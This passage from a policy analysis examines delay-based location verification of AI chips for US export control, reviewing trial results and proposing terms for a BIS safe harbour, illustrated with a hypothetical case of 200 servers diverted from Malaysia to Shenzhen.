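Slow replies prove much less. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from anywhere within 4,000 km of Singapore, including Johor and Shenzhen, and a busy network may have caused the delay. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call this one-sided evidence. Showing that a chip is in southern China would require a fast reply to a nearby landmark, perhaps in Hong Kong. A very slow reply can still be a reason to investigate, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out.

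### What the trials have shown

Alpay and Alpay tested the method on rented processors in June 2026. Using 168 public measurement points around the world, they located an Nvidia B200 to within 44 km of its advertised data centre. The closest point recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 km of it. The timings also ruled out all 11 false locations they listed.

An older V100 was further from the nearest usable landmark, and the timings could place it only within 270 km of its declared site. In another run, with 30 landmarks, the timings could identify only the continent. The machine was supposed to be in Sofia, but the timings alone could not rule out Reykjavik.

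An error of 270 km would matter in Taipei, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, but would hardly matter in Kuala Lumpur.

Nobody was trying to hide the machines in this trial, and the false locations were only points on a map, so the results don't show how often the method would catch a smuggler. Alpay and Alpay also timed replies that the host computer sent without the processor's signature, and they identified the processor by a separate test of its memory delays. One further landmark gave a physically impossible reading, apparently because its registered location was wrong, so any official system would also need someone to check the landmarks.

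Other tests used Nvidia's own security features. Researchers demonstrated location checks on H100 chips in servers rented from Google, according to Transformer. Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Earlier academic work cited in the technical outline achieved accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar accuracy in the United States with 450. Country-level accuracy therefore looks achievable where landmarks are dense. BIS would most need a false-alarm rate for a large fleet of AI chips in Southeast Asia, but nobody appears to have published one.

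### What the record leaves out

The method is limited when chips are switched off, as with the boxed servers at Megaspeed. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that it gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This gap matters because, according to Transformer, investigators have found that smuggling typically happens in transit.

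Tampering is a second limit, because a capable adversary might be able to falsify some readings. The evidence is stronger if the chip physically protects its key, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends. Sites near a restricted country need more landmarks or a second source of evidence, such as the authenticated satellite signals that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests.

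Location records also don't show who owns or rents a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a processor in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* supports location checks but accepts this objection, and recommends that regulators also examine ownership and cloud access.

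The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. It concludes that location checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. It favours a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up leads.

A verification record of this quality can excuse a chipmaker only for not knowing that a customer was diverting its chips. If the chips responded from the right country until they stopped responding, and the chipmaker then acted promptly, it had little reason to know about the diversion. The record can't excuse the chipmaker for failing to find out who the customer was.

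### Terms that follow from the evidence

**Which features qualify.** BIS could require that a chip's reply rule out every restricted country. A single accuracy figure in kilometres would be too strict in Johor or too lax in Taipei, which is much closer to a restricted country. With one landmark on site, the reply could take up to 19 milliseconds in Singapore but would have to take less than 2 in Taipei. BIS would also have to require a key held by the chip itself and set how often each chip must answer.

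CSET recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the landmarks and the reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's software uses Nvidia's own servers, so under a safe harbour Nvidia would produce the evidence used to excuse it. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS has no system for accrediting outside auditors of chip exports and would have to create one. CSET also recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS mandates any, so the first standard should probably be provisional.

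The safe harbour should cover both the chipmaker and the server maker, but only one party should be responsible for reporting each chip. CSET recommends something similar because chips change hands, and each seller may assume that another is monitoring them. A server maker that passes on everything it knows should keep its protection if the chipmaker then fails to report, but the customer that moved the chips should not be protected.

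A safe harbour should cover a customer's unauthorised resale or movement of a verifiable chip, and the seller's part in it. It should not cover a seller's own shipment to a forbidden buyer, or violations that depend on ownership or remote use. None of the six companies that BIS has fined since 2023 would have qualified.

Requiring a firm to report silence after one day would produce too many false reports, because data centres lose power and networks fail. Suppose smugglers are behind 2% of large orders, and 90% of smuggled orders go silent. Suppose also that a large group of servers goes silent for a day at some point in 20% of honest orders, but for two weeks in only 1%.

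| Length of silence | Smuggled orders per 1,000 | Honest orders per 1,000 | Chance that a silent order is smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 18 | 196 | 8% |
| Two weeks | 18 | about 10 | 65% |

These rates are invented, but real ones would probably follow the same pattern, since genuine faults get repaired. After a day without a reply, the chipmaker should ask the customer what happened. After two weeks it should have to tell BIS, whatever the customer has said. Servers still in their boxes need a separate deadline for their first reply, perhaps 60 days after delivery. BIS should adjust both periods once it has real fault rates.

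BIS would also have to read the reports. The Atlantic Council expects a full system to produce millions of data points a day and says BIS will need dedicated staff.

After a warning, a firm should stop selling to the customer until someone has resolved it. An inspector could choose silent servers at random, have the customer switch them on, and check their signed replies. If half of 200 silent servers had left the country, there would be about a 3% chance that five chosen at random were all still there. Avellar and Grunewald describe another check, in which the customer must deliver particular chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours.

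The chipmaker should still be free to ping chips that do not respond. BIS interprets "servicing" a chip broadly, so a chipmaker might stop looking for a diverted chip for fear that its messages would count as servicing. The EAR already let a person who reports a violation ask BIS for permission to keep dealing with the goods. A safe harbour could grant that permission in advance, but only for location checks.

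**The safe harbour should not protect knowing or wilful violations.** This term needs careful drafting because "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. If a 65% chance of smuggling counts as a high probability, every two-week silence would give the chipmaker knowledge, and it would lose the protection just when it needed it. The rule should say that an alert the firm reported on time is not by itself evidence of knowledge. An ignored alert would be evidence, as would an email in which a sales manager discussed sending the servers to Shenzhen.

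### What BIS could do without Congress

The four legal forms suit this evidence to different degrees.

| Form | Fit with location evidence | Could BIS adopt it by regulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Poor. It excuses the sale before anyone knows where the chips will end up. | Yes for licence requirements, but not for knowingly dealing in diverted goods |
| Affirmative defence | Fair. The firm must prove that it complied, so gaps in its records count against it. | Yes, for BIS's own civil cases |
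| Rebuttable presumption | Good for charges that depend on knowledge, but no help where liability is strict | Yes, for BIS's own civil cases |
| Penalty reduction | Good where liability is strict, though the firm still has a violation on its record | Yes, by amending its penalty guidelines |

BIS can do most of this alone. Under ECRA, the Commerce Department "may" impose civil penalties and can set standards for their size, so BIS can commit itself to leniency on stated conditions. ECRA also exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before issuing a rule. A later administration could withdraw the safe harbour just as quickly, so chipmakers have good reason to prefer a statute.

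BIS has already tied a trade privilege to location checks. Its AI Diffusion Rule created "National Validated End User" status, which let approved foreign data centres receive chips without individual licences. To qualify, applicants had to be able to show that chips had stayed in the intended country, and BIS named delay-based verification as one way to do so, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. BIS later decided not to enforce the rule, so it is good evidence of what BIS thinks it may do by regulation but no evidence of how well the condition would work.

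BIS could also put the reporting deadlines into licences for chips going to Malaysia or Thailand. The conditions it attached in 2026 to licences for chips going to China require the licensee to identify downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). But a licence binds only the parties to it, and a chipmaker that sells to an American server maker may not be a party.

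Some protections would require an act of Congress. ECRA itself forbids anyone to sell or service an item with knowledge of a violation, so BIS can decline to penalise that conduct but can't make it lawful in general. BIS also can't block private lawsuits or bind federal prosecutors, although the Justice Department could adopt a matching policy.

The most practical safe harbour is probably a BIS regulation that combines a presumption with a penalty reduction. The presumption would protect chipmakers from charges that depend on knowledge, and the penalty reduction would help exporters that are strictly liable.

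### Two hundred silent servers

Suppose a chipmaker sells chips to a California server maker, which exports 1,000 verifiable servers under licence to a buyer in Malaysia. Each server holds eight chips worth a total of $250,000. The servers respond normally to verification checks for three months, then 200 of them stop responding on the same weekend.

Broken chips are an unlikely explanation. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of an American supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45% of its processors a year. At that rate the buyer would replace 36 of its 8,000 chips in a year, but 1,600 have just gone silent together. A power or network fault could explain this, but it should not last for weeks. The buyer says it has put the servers into storage, and it orders $50 million worth of chips for 200 more. The silent servers are actually in Shenzhen, and the new ones would be sent there too.

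Under current law, the chipmaker has probably committed no violation so far and has no general duty to report the silence. If it tells BIS and refuses the new order, it will probably stay out of trouble. But it will get little formal credit, and BIS may still ask whether it missed earlier signs.

If the chipmaker fills the order, it is in a much worse position. The silence is a red flag, and an unchecked claim that the chips are in storage is not a satisfactory explanation when the buyer could switch a server on. BIS could charge the chipmaker under General Prohibition Ten and seek up to $100 million, twice the value of the new chips. At Nvidia's margins, the sale would bring in about $37.5 million in gross profit, so a chipmaker that cared only about money would go ahead if it put the chance of the maximum penalty below 37.5%.

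Full civil immunity removes that risk. The chipmaker would gain nothing by reporting and would give up $37.5 million by refusing the order. Even if the location system worked, the chipmaker would have a financial reason to ignore it, and only criminal law would restrain it.

A conditional presumption leads to a different result. Suppose the deadline is 14 days, and the chipmaker reports on day 12 and holds the new order. BIS must then presume that the chipmaker did not know about the diversion of the first 200 servers, and can't use the report to prove that it did. An inspector asks the buyer to switch on five of the silent servers. The buyer can't produce them, so the chipmaker cuts it off. If the servers had been in storage, the chipmaker would have lost a few weeks and annoyed a customer.

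Suppose the chipmaker says nothing and fills the order on day 30. It loses the presumption for everything it does after day 14. It again faces up to $100 million for the second order, and BIS has a dated alert, a missed deadline and an invoice to prove its case. But it should keep the presumption for what it did before the deadline. If a firm lost all its protection over one late report, it would have no reason to report at all once it was a day late.

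| Rule | Reports by day 14 and stops selling | Says nothing and fills the new order |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | Probably no violation, but no assurance from BIS | Up to $100 million if BIS proves knowledge |
| Full civil immunity | No penalty | No penalty, and about $37.5 million in gross profit |
| Conditional presumption | BIS presumes that the firm did not know | Up to $100 million, with the firm's own records as evidence |

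The result is worse for a chipmaker that sold directly to the Malaysian buyer. As the exporter, it could be strictly liable for the first 200 servers if the buyer had meant them for China from the start, and a presumption about knowledge would not help. The maximum penalty on the chips in those servers would be $100 million, or $10 million after a 90% reduction for reporting on time. If the chipmaker stayed silent and exported the second batch too, it would lose the reduction and could owe up to $200 million for both batches.
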